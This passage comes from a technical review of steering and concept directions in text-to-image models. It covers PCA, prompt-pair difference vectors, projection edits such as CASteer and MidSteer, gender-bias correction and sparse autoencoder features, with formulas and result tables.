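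| Comparison with random vectors | Yes, of the same length | No |
| Prompt | None | The concept's name |
| Result | Several nameable components | Mostly no coherent change |

The comparison involves too many differences to show that Stable Diffusion lacks concept directions. The only explanation with direct evidence is that PCA works less well on varied pictures. Haas and colleagues kept the layer and the kind of intervention the same for churches and bedrooms, so neither can explain why the components there were harder to interpret. Like the church pictures, Stable Diffusion's pictures of birds show one kind of thing in any position and from any angle, and "happiness" doesn't even specify what is in the picture.

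Zhang and colleagues also found their directions in models of narrow image collections, and even there some directions combined two properties, such as the thickness and width of a digit. However, Asyrp's averaged vectors also worked on images of churches. Varied pictures may therefore make PCA's components hard to name, but a concept chosen in advance could still have a usable direction.

The number of images may matter too. Haas and colleagues ran PCA on more samples than would fit in memory at once, while Chefer and colleagues had 100 images per concept. According to *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has 1,280 channels on an 8×8 grid. That makes 81,920 numbers, compared with 32,768 in the face model.

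A standard result on PCA in high dimensions illustrates the difficulty. Suppose all directions in this space have the same variance except one, for pose, which has more. For PCA's first component to come within 45 degrees of the pose direction, that direction needs about 820 times the variance of each other direction with 100 images, and about 19 times with 5,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the required ratio is lower, but it still falls as the number of images grows.

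The calculation assumes that PCA treats each image's whole grid as one list, as Haas and colleagues did. If it treats each grid position as a separate example, as in ICE, 100 images provide 6,400 examples of 1,280 numbers each, which is plenty. But a component then has no separate entries for different positions, so it can't represent an image's layout. Chefer and colleagues don't say which version they used, or whether they fitted separate components for each timestep.

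The choice of layers is harder to assess. PCA on the bottleneck alone might have failed because that layer has little effect on Stable Diffusion's images. Chefer and colleagues avoided this by also changing what the skip connections carry. But PCA ranks each layer's components by variance, so the first component might represent lighting in one layer and the subject's size in another. Removing "component 1" from several layers at once would then change both. Haas and colleagues had a similar problem across timesteps, because they joined components of the same rank from every timestep, yet they still got clear results on faces. However, they worked in only one layer, and the leading sources of variation in aligned faces may keep their order better.

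Fitting components separately for each concept also limits what PCA can find. PCA subtracts the average activation, which removes whatever all the bird pictures share. The components can then represent how one picture of a bird differs from another, such as in species, pose or background, but little of what makes it a bird. Conceptor, by contrast, must find words that together produce the concept from nothing. Unsurprisingly, then, PCA gives a poor account of "bird" in the sense that Chefer and colleagues wanted. A component could still change birds in a consistent way, which is all that steering requires.

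The prompt could also have counteracted the removals, because Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers use the concept's name again at every timestep and may restore part of what was removed. The face model has no prompt, so its removals could not be counteracted this way.

Varied pictures and the use of removal seem the most likely causes. The evidence from churches supports the first, and removal would make even a perfect component look inconsistent. One could easily distinguish between these causes by adding the same multiple of each of the same twenty components to all the test images and comparing the results with those from random vectors of equal length. If the changes were still incoherent, removal alone would not explain the incoherence.

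### Later work with PCA

In their appendices, Chefer and colleagues also tested Conceptor with an older version of Stable Diffusion that has a different text encoder, with a loss based on CLIP, and with unfamiliar objects such as a toy sloth. Conceptor's word lists remained understandable in these tests, which did not include the PCA, k-means or NMF baselines.

Later papers have mostly not repeated the experiment. *Revelio* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders instead, on the grounds that diffusion models are too complex and nonlinear for interpretable components to be found directly in their activations. The paper assumes this rather than showing it, and the claim is too broad, since PCA did find interpretable components in a face model. *SCALEX* makes the more modest objection that PCA's directions are hard to use on a large scale because someone must still inspect them and decide what they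 mean.

Two other papers kept PCA, and kept fitting it to one concept at a time, but applied it to something other than activations. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, generate about 5,000 images from a prompt and run PCA on their CLIP vectors. A component of CLIP vectors is not something one can add to the U-Net, so the researchers train a small change to the weights of the cross-attention layers, called an adapter, for each component $v_i$. The training loss is

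$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the adapter causes in the image's CLIP vector. By default the adapters have rank one, which makes them closer to steering than they may seem. A rank-one adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + ba^T$, so for an input $x$ the layer's output becomes

$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

The adapter thus always adds the same vector $b$, but in an amount that depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector in the same amount for every input.

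Most of the experiments used SDXL-DMD, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four denoising steps. A language model labelled each slider from pairs of images with and without its change. In a user study, people judged images made with random slider combinations to be more diverse than SDXL-DMD's own images 72% of the time. Sliders trained on "person", with a face-recognition network in place of CLIP, also worked for "police" and "athlete", and to some extent even for "dog".

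These results show that fitting PCA to a single concept can change a text-to-image model's output in ways that people can name. They don't show that such directions were already present in the U-Net, because the loss trains each adapter to make a consistent change in CLIP's space across images. Gandikota and colleagues also found that some concepts vary more than others. The 50th component for "person" had about as much variance as the 20th for "waterfalls", so 50 components per concept, the number used in the Stable Diffusion experiment, may be too many for some concepts and too few for others.

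Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, come nearer to the original idea, since they add PCA's vectors directly, without training adapters. They add them to the vector for the concept's word in the prompt, after the text encoder. To find the directions, they generate 10,000 images from one prompt and repeatedly pick two of them. They add noise to one image, let the model predict the clean version $f$, and measure the squared distance from $f$ to the other image $z$. The gradient of this distance with respect to the word's vector is

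$$g = 2J^T(f - z)$$

where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to that vector. The gradient contains only differences that a change to the word could affect. Suppose two pictures of dogs differ by 3 in camera angle and by 1 in breed, and the word "dog" affects only the breed, so that $J^T = (0, 1)$. PCA on the raw differences would probably rank camera angle first. The gradient is $2(0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1) = 2$ and depends on the breed alone. PCA on U-Net activations has no such filter, which could be another reason why its components were hard to name.

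The researchers first tried the method on a small model of coloured shapes, where they knew which properties could vary. The space that PCA recovered contained 94–97% of the true one. A component could lie in the right space and still mix colour and size, so this result does not show that each component matched one property.

In the large models, the vectors changed images about three times as much as random vectors of the same length, as measured by DreamSim, a metric of visual difference. For "cat", for example, the distance was 0.230 with the vector and 0.068 with a random one. The Stable Diffusion experiment lacked this control.

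Skierś and colleagues had a vision-language model compare 300 pairs of images to identify what had changed. It chose the concept's own attributes as the main difference in 96.7% of pairs for PCA, compared with 94.0% for SliderSpace. Composition, background and style changed much less. The result is impressive, but Chefer and colleagues asked a different question. Each comparison covers one pair, so a direction that made one dog larger and another fluffier could score perfectly, because both are changes to the dog. Skierś and colleagues show examples of directions with consistent effects, but acknowledge that some directions have no clear interpretation and don't report what share these make up.

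## Concept directions from contrasting examples in text-to-image models

Chefer and colleagues tested only components found without labels. Labelled examples are easy to make for a text-to-image model, because a prompt can request the same picture with or without the concept. Researchers run the model on both prompts, record the activations and average the differences. This gives the same difference of means that is used in classifiers as an alternative to separating vectors. It is the closest counterpart to a supervised CAV in current generators.

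### Prompt pairs and projection

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) applies this recipe to the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser. For the cartoon dog Snoopy, it uses 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). For nudity, it uses 210 pairs, one for each combination of 15 subjects and 14 settings. The images for both prompts in a pair start from the same noise.

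A cross-attention layer outputs a list of numbers for every patch of the image. For each layer and timestep, the researchers average these lists over all patches and pairs, separately with and without the concept. They then subtract the average without the concept from the average with it and scale the result to length one. Averaging over patches discards the concept's location, so unlike a CAV in a convolutional layer, the resulting vector cannot represent "Snoopy on the left".

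To remove the concept, they change the output $c$ at each patch to

$$c' = c - \beta\,(s \cdot c)\,s$$

where $s$ is the concept vector for that layer and timestep. The dot product $s \cdot c$ estimates how much of the concept the patch contains. In a picture of Snoopy, it is high for the patches that produce the dog and low elsewhere, so the edit mostly affects the dog.

With $\beta = 1$, the formula is a projection that sets the output's component along $s$ to zero. CASteer uses $\beta = 2$, which reverses the component. For example, if $s = (1, 0)$, an output of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(-3, 4)$ and keeps its length of 5. But an output of $(-3, 4)$ would become $(3, 4)$ and gain the concept. A variant called clipping prevents this by not changing patches whose dot product with $s$ is negative.

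The vector is the same for every image, but the size of the step differs from patch to patch. This variation is essential. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of the Snoopy vector instead, Snoopy mostly stayed in the picture, as the table shows. It gives the CLIP similarity between images and the name of the character in the prompt, and the FID between images made with and without the edit. A low FID means the edit barely changed those images. SPM and DoCo are erasure methods that require training.

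| Method (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Snoopy: CLIP similarity | Mickey Mouse: CLIP similarity | Mickey Mouse: FID | Legislator: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – |
| Fixed step of 2, clipped | 72.8 | 70.8 | 139.5 | – |
| CASteer, clipped | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 37.1 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 5.6 |

After CASteer removed Snoopy, human raters still found him in only 3.3% of its images, compared with 44.4% for SPM. But CASteer also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse a good deal, and even pictures of legislators. DoCo removed Snoopy almost as well and changed other pictures far less. CASteer's advantage over both trained methods is with prompts that describe a character without naming it. For prompts such as "a mouse from Disneyland", raters judged that CASteer removed Mickey better than SPM in 84% of comparisons and worse in 2%.

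The results for nudity are stronger. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 7 in those from CASteer with clipping. The best earlier method left 18. On ordinary captions, CLIP similarity hardly changed (31.3 before, 31.1 after), and FID improved slightly. These averages show that the images remained good, but they don't measure how much each image changed.

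The results also depend on which layers are edited. Editing any single cross-attention layer had almost no effect, while editing most of them could change the layout of a portrait or the person's identity. In Stable Diffusion XL, editing only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style but left much more of Snoopy. Vectors for the outputs of self-attention layers produced unnatural images.

The timestep matters less than the bottleneck studies might suggest. For Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers computed one vector per layer from SDXL-Turbo, a version that can generate an image in one step, and used these vectors at all 30 steps of the ordinary model. Snoopy's CLIP similarity fell from 74.3 to 48.7. One vector per layer may suffice because cross-attention outputs depend heavily on the prompt, which stays the same throughout generation.

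### Images from the vector alone

To see what a concept vector contains, Gaintseva and colleagues replace the output of every cross-attention layer with that vector. The denoiser then receives no other information from the prompt. Every patch gets the same vector, so any layout in the picture must come from the starting noise and the rest of the network.

The test produces recognizable concepts, which activation maximization did not do for a classifier's CAVs without added constraints. It also exposes unwanted content in the vectors. All the images from the "hat" vector show women or girls wearing hats, and those from the "polka dot dress" vector show only female figures. The "Snoopy" vector produces a boy with a Snoopy, and the "angry" and "happy" vectors produce images in particular visual styles.

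The researchers suggest that such images reveal how the model represents a concept, including its hidden associations. They also point out a simpler cause, which is that some prompt pairs were like "a girl with a hat" and "a girl". Subtraction should cancel the girl, who appears in both prompts, but not anything specific to a girl in a hat, such as a style of hat that the model draws mainly on women. Repeating the test with vectors from "a man with a hat" would show how much of the association comes from the pairs.

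A vector can also look more entangled in this test than it is in use. Without a prompt to specify who wears the hat, the model may generate a woman by default. When someone adds the same vector to a picture of a man, the prompt still specifies a man. The test is therefore useful for identifying possible side effects, which then need checking in edited images.

### When projection is the best linear edit

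CASteer's formula is a heuristic. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, work out when it is the best available edit. They consider all edits that multiply an activation $x$ by a matrix and add a constant. An existing method called LEACE finds the edit of this kind that leaves no covariance between the activation and the concept's label, so that a linear predictor can learn nothing about the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For one concept, its solution simplifies to

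$$f(x) = x - \big(w \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\delta$ is the difference of means. The separating vector $w$ is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, scaled so that $w \cdot \delta = 1$. The edit therefore uses $w$ to measure the concept and removes it along $\delta$. If $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, $w$ and $\delta$ point the same way, and the formula becomes CASteer's projection with $\beta = 1$.

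Real activations seldom meet these conditions, and neither does the earlier example with stripes and brightness, where $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, -0.8)$. Plain projection and LEACE both remove the covariance with stripes, but plain projection changes the activations more. Even after subtracting the average, it erases all variation in the first number, including the part due to brightness, and the mean squared change is 1.25. LEACE keeps the part that the second number predicts, which lowers the change to 0.61.

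The same paper extends the theory to replacing one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles. CASteer computes a vector from horse-and-motorcycle pairs and reflects activations with $\beta = 2$. The researchers prove that reflection is optimal, under the same conditions on the activations, if every example belongs to one of two groups and the user wants to swap the two groups. Neither of these last two conditions holds here, since cows belong to neither group and the user wants motorcycles to stay as they are.

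Their own method, MidSteer, requires only that the edited activations relate to the "horse" label as the original ones related to the "motorcycle" label. If the two concepts are equally common, the best edit is

$$f(x) = x + \big(w_h \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,(\delta_m - \delta_h)$$

where $\delta_h$ and $\delta_m$ are the differences of means for horses and motorcycles, and $w_h$ measures the amount of horse. Suppose horses lie at $(1, 0)$, motorcycles at $(0, 1)$ and the average at zero, with $w_h = (1, 0)$. MidSteer moves the horse to $(0, 1)$ and leaves the motorcycle where it is, whereas a reflection swaps them.

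In Stable Diffusion XL, the methods' results matched the theoretical predictions. The table shows CLIP similarities. LEACE-Switch is the version of LEACE for symmetric swaps.

| Method | Horse prompts: similarity to "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: similarity to "motorcycle" | Cow prompts: FID from original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
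| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left motorcycles alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CASteer, which evidently ran without clipping. Motorcycle activations have a negative dot product with a vector that points from motorcycles to horses, so clipping would probably have protected them. The improvement for cows is better evidence for the theory, since LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, which both account for the covariance of the activations, changed cows much less than CASteer did.

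The guarantee of the smallest change applies to activations, not to images. When Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to switch violence to peace, the violence score fell from 99.6 to 6.0 at the highest strength, compared with 20.8 for plain steering. But MidSteer changed the images more, with an FID from the originals of 135, compared with 122 for plain steering. MidSteer also needs more data, since the researchers estimated $\Sigma$ from 50,000 samples. The theory covers only linear information, so a concept that follows a curved path through activation space could survive the edit.

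### One gender vector for many professions

Text-to-image models draw almost all nurses as women and almost all CEOs as men. To try to correct this, researchers add a vector for "man" or "woman", chosen at random for each image, and count the men and women in the results. They use the same two vectors for every profession, so the counts also show how consistently each vector works across professions.

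Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, find their vectors by optimization instead of averaging. They generate 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman", add noise to them, and have Stable Diffusion 1.4 predict the noise from the prompt "a photo of a person". The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a vector $v$ that the researchers add to the bottleneck activation:

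$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{“a photo of a person”}, v) \big\rVert^2$$

The images show women but the prompt does not mention them, so the vector can lower the error by supplying the missing concept. The same vector is used at every timestep. This procedure selects the vector for its effect on the output, whereas a difference of means describes how activations differ between two kinds of prompt. That could explain why the procedure works in Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, even though Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues found that swapping that layer's activation between images did almost nothing. The optimization doesn't limit the vector's length, so the vector may push the activation further than any swap would.

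The vectors learned from "person" transferred to many professions but had little effect on some. Across 36 professions, the average share of the more common gender fell from 84% to about 59%. Doctors went from 96% one gender to an even split, but construction workers went only from 100% to 90%, and hairdressers from 96% to 86%. If the "woman" vector was applied to half of the construction worker images and only 10% of all those images showed women, it succeeded at most 20% of the time.

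Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, return to prompt pairs and cross-attention. They found that simply adding a gender vector can produce figures with mixed attributes, and that no single strength suits every prompt. A small step may not overcome the model's bias, while a large one can turn "a male nurse" into a woman. EquiSteer therefore works in three stages:

1. At the first timestep, it measures the largest dot product between any patch's output and each attribute vector at one chosen layer. If the value is above a threshold, the prompt has probably specified the attribute already, and EquiSteer leaves the image alone.
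2. Otherwise, it projects out all the attribute vectors, which removes the signals for both "man" and "woman".
3. It then adds the vector for the randomly chosen attribute, with a strength equal to the average value for prompts that name the attribute.

The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of eight professions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the parity gap, the average distance between a gender's share of the images and one half. Their vectors reduced this gap from 0.403 to 0.051, compared with 0.244 for Li and colleagues' vectors. The share of women among CEOs rose from 3% to 48%, and the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43%. The share of women among technicians rose only from 0.7% to 37.5%, so the "woman" vector succeeded at most 75% of the time.

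Each stage contributed to the result. The right column gives the share of images showing a man when the prompt specified one.

| Stages in use | Parity gap for neutral prompts | Men when the prompt specifies a man |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 0.165 | 88% |
| Projecting out, then adding | 0.095 | 73% |
| All three | 0.051 | 99.5% |

Much of EquiSteer's success therefore comes from reading the activations before changing them. Adding the vector without this step still reduced the gap by more than half, so the direction itself has a fairly consistent effect. But parity is a weak test of consistency, because if both vectors failed on a fifth of the images, the failures would cancel and the genders would still balance.

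The method also reduced the gaps for other attributes, though unevenly. In Stable Diffusion XL, the gap for race fell from 0.172 to 0.042, but the gap for body type fell only from 0.317 to 0.220. In SANA, a recent diffusion transformer, prompts with several people were the hardest case for gender, and the gap fell from 0.295 to 0.155. Gaintseva and colleagues suspect this is because EquiSteer makes one decision for the whole image and cannot control two people separately.

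General quality scores hardly changed, but they do not measure whether an edit that changes a nurse's gender to male also makes the nurse older or changes the room. Comparing age and race before and after a gender edit, as InterFaceGAN did for faces, would show whether those attributes changed too.

*SCALEX* uses prompt contrasts to measure such associations without changing any images. It records bottleneck activations for "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and compares the cosine distances from the neutral activation to the other two. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the neutral prompts for chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to the male version, while the one for teachers was more balanced. The professions closest to the male version also had the fewest women in generated images. Replacing "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" barely changed the ranking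 of professions (a correlation of 0.92), but using titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." changed it more (0.72).

### Opposites, sums and large steps

If a concept has a linear direction, subtracting its vector should remove what adding it produces. Li and colleagues tested this on 931 prompts that tend to produce sexual images. The original model produced inappropriate images for 37% of them. Subtracting a vector for "sexual" lowered this to 30%. Adding instead a vector for the opposite concept, trained on images generated with "sexual" as a negative prompt, lowered it to 22%. The researchers attribute the difference to subtraction pushing activations in a direction on which the vector was never trained.

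In diffusion transformers, adding a concept vector also works better than subtracting one. In PixArt-α, adding vectors computed from 35 prompt pairs increased a concept smoothly as the step grew, and a vector for surprise computed from pictures of people also worked on a cat. Subtracting a vector often did little, probably because the prompt continued to supply the concept through cross-attention. CASteer largely avoids this problem because it subtracts more from patches that contain more of the concept.

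Principal components can also serve as directions for such contrasts. In the PixArt experiments, PCA of all the activations, with and without the concept, gave results similar to mean differences, and combining the first two components worked better than using the first alone. When half of the prompts contain the concept and the other half are the same prompts without it, the concept is a major source of variation, but it was not in Chefer and colleagues' experiment.

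Vectors for different concepts can be added together, but adding more can make the images worse. When Li and colleagues added age and race vectors to a gender vector, the balance between men and women did not get worse. EquiSteer reduced gaps in gender, race, age and body type at the same time. But when Li and colleagues combined vectors against seven kinds of harmful content, each additional vector made the images safer but also worse. They noticed that a long combined vector pulls the image away from the prompt, and kept only two of the seven.

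The usable range of strengths depends on the model. With CASteer's nudity vector and no clipping, FID on ordinary captions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 13.3 at $\beta = 2$ to 21.1 at 2.5 and 51.1 at 4, but it hardly changed in Stable Diffusion XL and SANA. Stronger steps were not always more effective. In SANA, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 4 increased the number of exposed body parts from 9 to 21 without clipping, but the number stayed at 2 with clipping. This would be expected if the unclipped edit turned negative amounts of the concept into positive ones.

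### Vectors from text that change images

All these vectors come from prompts, so they could represent how a model processes a word more than how it draws the thing the word names. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* by computing one vector from text and another from images. They use UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which uses the same weights to produce text and images one token at a time, without denoising steps. An image token is a code for part of a picture.

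The researchers chose eight concepts, each with two opposite poles: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth, left-right position and colour. For each concept, they made 100 minimal pairs in text and 100 in images. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For text, they recorded the activation at the last word. For an image pair, an editing model made the same person happier and sadder, and the researchers averaged the activations over all image tokens. The steering vector is the average difference between the paired activations, scaled to length one. They added a multiple of this vector to every generated token in a small group of layers.

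A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then judges the results. It sees the steered and unsteered outputs for the same prompt in random order and chooses the one that shows more of a given pole, such as happiness. A correct choice scores 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scores 0. The researchers average the scores over 20 prompts and a range of strengths. They call the ratio between the two vectors' scores recovery:

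$$\text{recovery on images} = \frac{\text{score of the text-derived vector on images}}{\text{score of the image-derived vector on images}}$$

Average recovery on images was 84% in the middle layers of UniAR. In the other direction, image-derived vectors recovered 74% of the effect of text-derived ones on text. The table gives each concept's averages over all three models and all layer groups tested, ordered by recovery on text.

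| Concept | Recovery on text | Recovery on images |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 95% | 95% |
| Colour | 88% | 97% |
| Depth | 82% | 93% |
| Chaos | 70% | 106% |
| Cleanness | 69% | 97% |
| Age | 60% | 145% |
| Size | 32% | 112% |
| Left-right position | 1% | 8% |

A text-derived vector can have a recovery above 100% and still fail on many images, because recovery is measured relative to the image-derived vector, which may itself be weak. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text-derived vectors averaged more than 100% recovery on images, but the image-derived vectors scored only about 0.44, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

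Steering left-right position mostly failed, even with vectors from the same medium. The image-derived vector had moderate success only on images in UniAR. The failures may be partly due to the method. Averaging over all image tokens discards most of the information about where something is, and adding the same vector to every token doesn't favor one side of the image over the other. CASteer also averages over patches, so it would probably have the same difficulty. A vector with separate entries for each position, like Li and colleagues' bottleneck vector, would be a fairer test of whether position has a direction.

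The judge agreed with human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed on 81% of cases. That is adequate for comparing averages over many outputs, but not for deciding whether a single edit worked. The judge's emotion score also doesn't measure side effects, so an edit that made a person look happier and ten years younger would still get full marks.

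Zeng and colleagues found that at 60% of the maximum strength they tested, images kept about 90% of their original coherence, and the concept score had already reached more than 90% of its peak. Text degraded sooner. At 40% of the maximum strength, where its concept score peaked, fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its normal level. Images therefore have a usable range of strengths, but the researchers had to find it separately for each model and each type of transfer.

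The vectors give mixed evidence on whether the models represent images and text in a unified way. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy images is more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences, so images and text occupy separate regions. Yet the image-derived and text-derived happy-sad vectors have a cosine of 0.47, while random vectors stay within about 0.03 of zero. For size and depth, the cosine is close to zero, although the text-derived vectors generally changed images about as well as the image-derived ones did. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can apparently have the same visible effect, so a concept like size may not have a single direction.

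Seven of the eight concepts transferred to images, but the researchers picked concepts that people commonly steer or study, so this is not an estimate of how many concepts have usable directions. They also tried a few less obvious concepts in UniAR. A vector from colloquial to formal language gave people more formal clothes. A vector from English to French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters and made people look more feminine. The sentence pairs differed only in language, so the change in gender must come from associations within the model, and better-matched pairs would not remove it.

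## Sparse autoencoders as a source of concept directions

Computing a difference of means requires choosing a concept first. PCA doesn't, but most of the components it found in Stable Diffusion were hard to name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels and splits activations into thousands of vectors, called features. If many features match single concepts, a user could look up a direction for beards or tiger stripes instead of computing one.

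### Training a large dictionary

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo. They recorded how much a block of layers changes the activation at each position of a 16×16 grid, for 1.5 million prompts. This gave 384 million examples per block, each a list of 1,280 numbers. For one such list $h$, the SAE computes a coefficient for every feature and then rebuilds the list:

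$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b')\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, 5,120 of them, or four times as many as there are channels. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert h - \hat h_{\text{unused}}\rVert^2$$

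where $\hat h_{\text{unused}}$ is a reconstruction from features that have been inactive for a long time. Without this second term, many features might never become active. With it, none stayed unused.

Sparsity can let an SAE find more concepts than a layer has channels. Suppose a layer has two channels and three concepts, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and every patch shows exactly one concept. If the concepts are equally common and equally strong, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any direction. It can also return at most two components. An SAE with three features and $k = 1$ can find all three concepts. For a patch with activation $(-1, 1.73)$, the dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. TopK keeps only the 2, and multiplying the second direction by 2 reconstructs the activation.

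The example works because the concepts don't occur together. A patch with one unit each of the first two concepts has the activation $(0.5, 0.87)$, and its dot product with each concept's direction is only 0.5. A dictionary with more features than channels always has some such interference, which stays small only if few features are active at once.

Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with principal components. For each vector, they took ten images from the 5% in which it was most active and computed the average CLIP similarity between them. In the block with the strongest effect on composition, SAE features scored 0.76, the first 50 principal components 0.66, all the components 0.58, and random images 0.57. Using more components lowered PCA's score, so the SAE's advantage can't come only from its larger dictionary. The comparison covers only how interpretable the vectors are, because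 the researchers did not add principal components to activations.

### Features in four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 blocks with cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn and chose the four whose removal changed images most. They switch a feature on by adding a multiple of its vector to the block's output, either everywhere or within a region drawn by the user, and switch it off by subtracting the vector. They don't replace the output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, because errors in the reconstruction would also change the image.

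The table gives the role they suggest for each block.

| Block | Suggested role | Typical effect of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Adds or removes whole elements, such as a string of lights |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Very subtle |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Changes details such as ears or buttons, if the context fits |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Puts a tiger's stripes on a cat or a pirate's face |

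The weak effect of the bottleneck agrees with the swapping experiments in Stable Diffusion. Features in up.0.1 also act locally. In one test, they changed pixels by an average of 99 units inside the area where they were active and 35 outside it, compared with 129 and 106 for features in down.2.1.

The features also worked without retraining in the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, which takes many steps. The only complication was classifier-free guidance, which computes $w$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $(w - 1)$ times the prediction without it, where $w$ is the guidance factor. Suppose a feature changes each prediction by $\delta$. Adding it to both changes the result by only $\delta$, whereas adding it only to the prediction with the prompt changes the result by $w\delta$. Adding it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the other changes the result by $(2w -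 1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ when $w$ is 7.5. This fits the researchers' results. A tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it to both predictions, even at double strength, and adding it to the one with the prompt while subtracting it from the other worked best.

To score the features, the researchers had GPT-4o name each one from images in which it was inactive, increasingly active and most active. The names were satisfactory only for down.2.1. In that block, CLIP similarity between a feature's name and its top images averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the name. To test causal effect, they gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one feature at a time, with the block's others off. The resulting images had an average similarity of 0.19 to the feature's name. This is good evidence because GPT-4o had not seen those images,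 but an average doesn't show how many features worked.

Features often stayed inactive when their concept was present. Among images made from the 100 prompts closest to a feature's name, the feature was active in 60% and covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40%. Poor names or images that did not follow the prompt may explain some of these misses.

### When layout and style appear

SDXL Turbo can finish an image in one step, so it is of little use for studying the order in which concepts form. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate SAEs on activations from the start, middle and end of generation, in the bottleneck and two neighbouring blocks.

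One study named sparse autoencoder features without a language model. An automatic pipeline outlined and labelled the objects in 40,000 generated images. A feature received an object's label if the overlap between the area where it was active and the area inside the object's outline was more than half of their combined area. The researchers then used the labels to predict where each object in a new prompt would appear.

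Predictions from the bottleneck had an average overlap of about 0.26 with the finished objects even at the first step, when the model's estimate of the final image shows nothing recognizable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of generation, but features kept getting more specific. Late in generation, the area predicted for a church left out its doors and windows, probably because more specific features had replaced broader ones there.

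The researchers then changed the bottleneck at each stage. To control layout, they tried to move one of ten objects, such as a bee or a book, into a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. To control style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. For layout, the table shows the share of objects whose centre landed in the intended quarter (25% by chance). For style, it shows the share of images whose CLIP similarity to the style increased, the average increase, and how much the edits changed the images overall.

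| Stage of the edit | Object in the right quarter | Style similarity rose | Average rise | Overall change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Edits made early in generation can move objects, and edits made midway can change style without disturbing the layout. Early style edits changed the composition but did not produce the intended style, and final edits altered only fine texture. This matches Park and colleagues' finding that early edits in face models change coarse properties.

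The evidence for layout is convincing for early and final edits but less clear for middle ones. The strength setting was 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for final ones, so weaker edits could explain part of the drop from 80% to 35%. However, the researchers observed that middle edits distorted the picture or turned an object in the target area into the intended one. In one case, a teacup became a book while the large book elsewhere stayed in place, as one would expect if the positions were already fixed.

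The style result is based on only three concepts. Any increase in similarity also counted as a success, and random changes would increase it about half the time. For the early and final stages, the researchers used the features whose labels were closest to those of the middle-stage features. Some early edits may therefore have failed because the SAE had no good cartoon feature at that stage, rather than because a cartoon style can't be set early.

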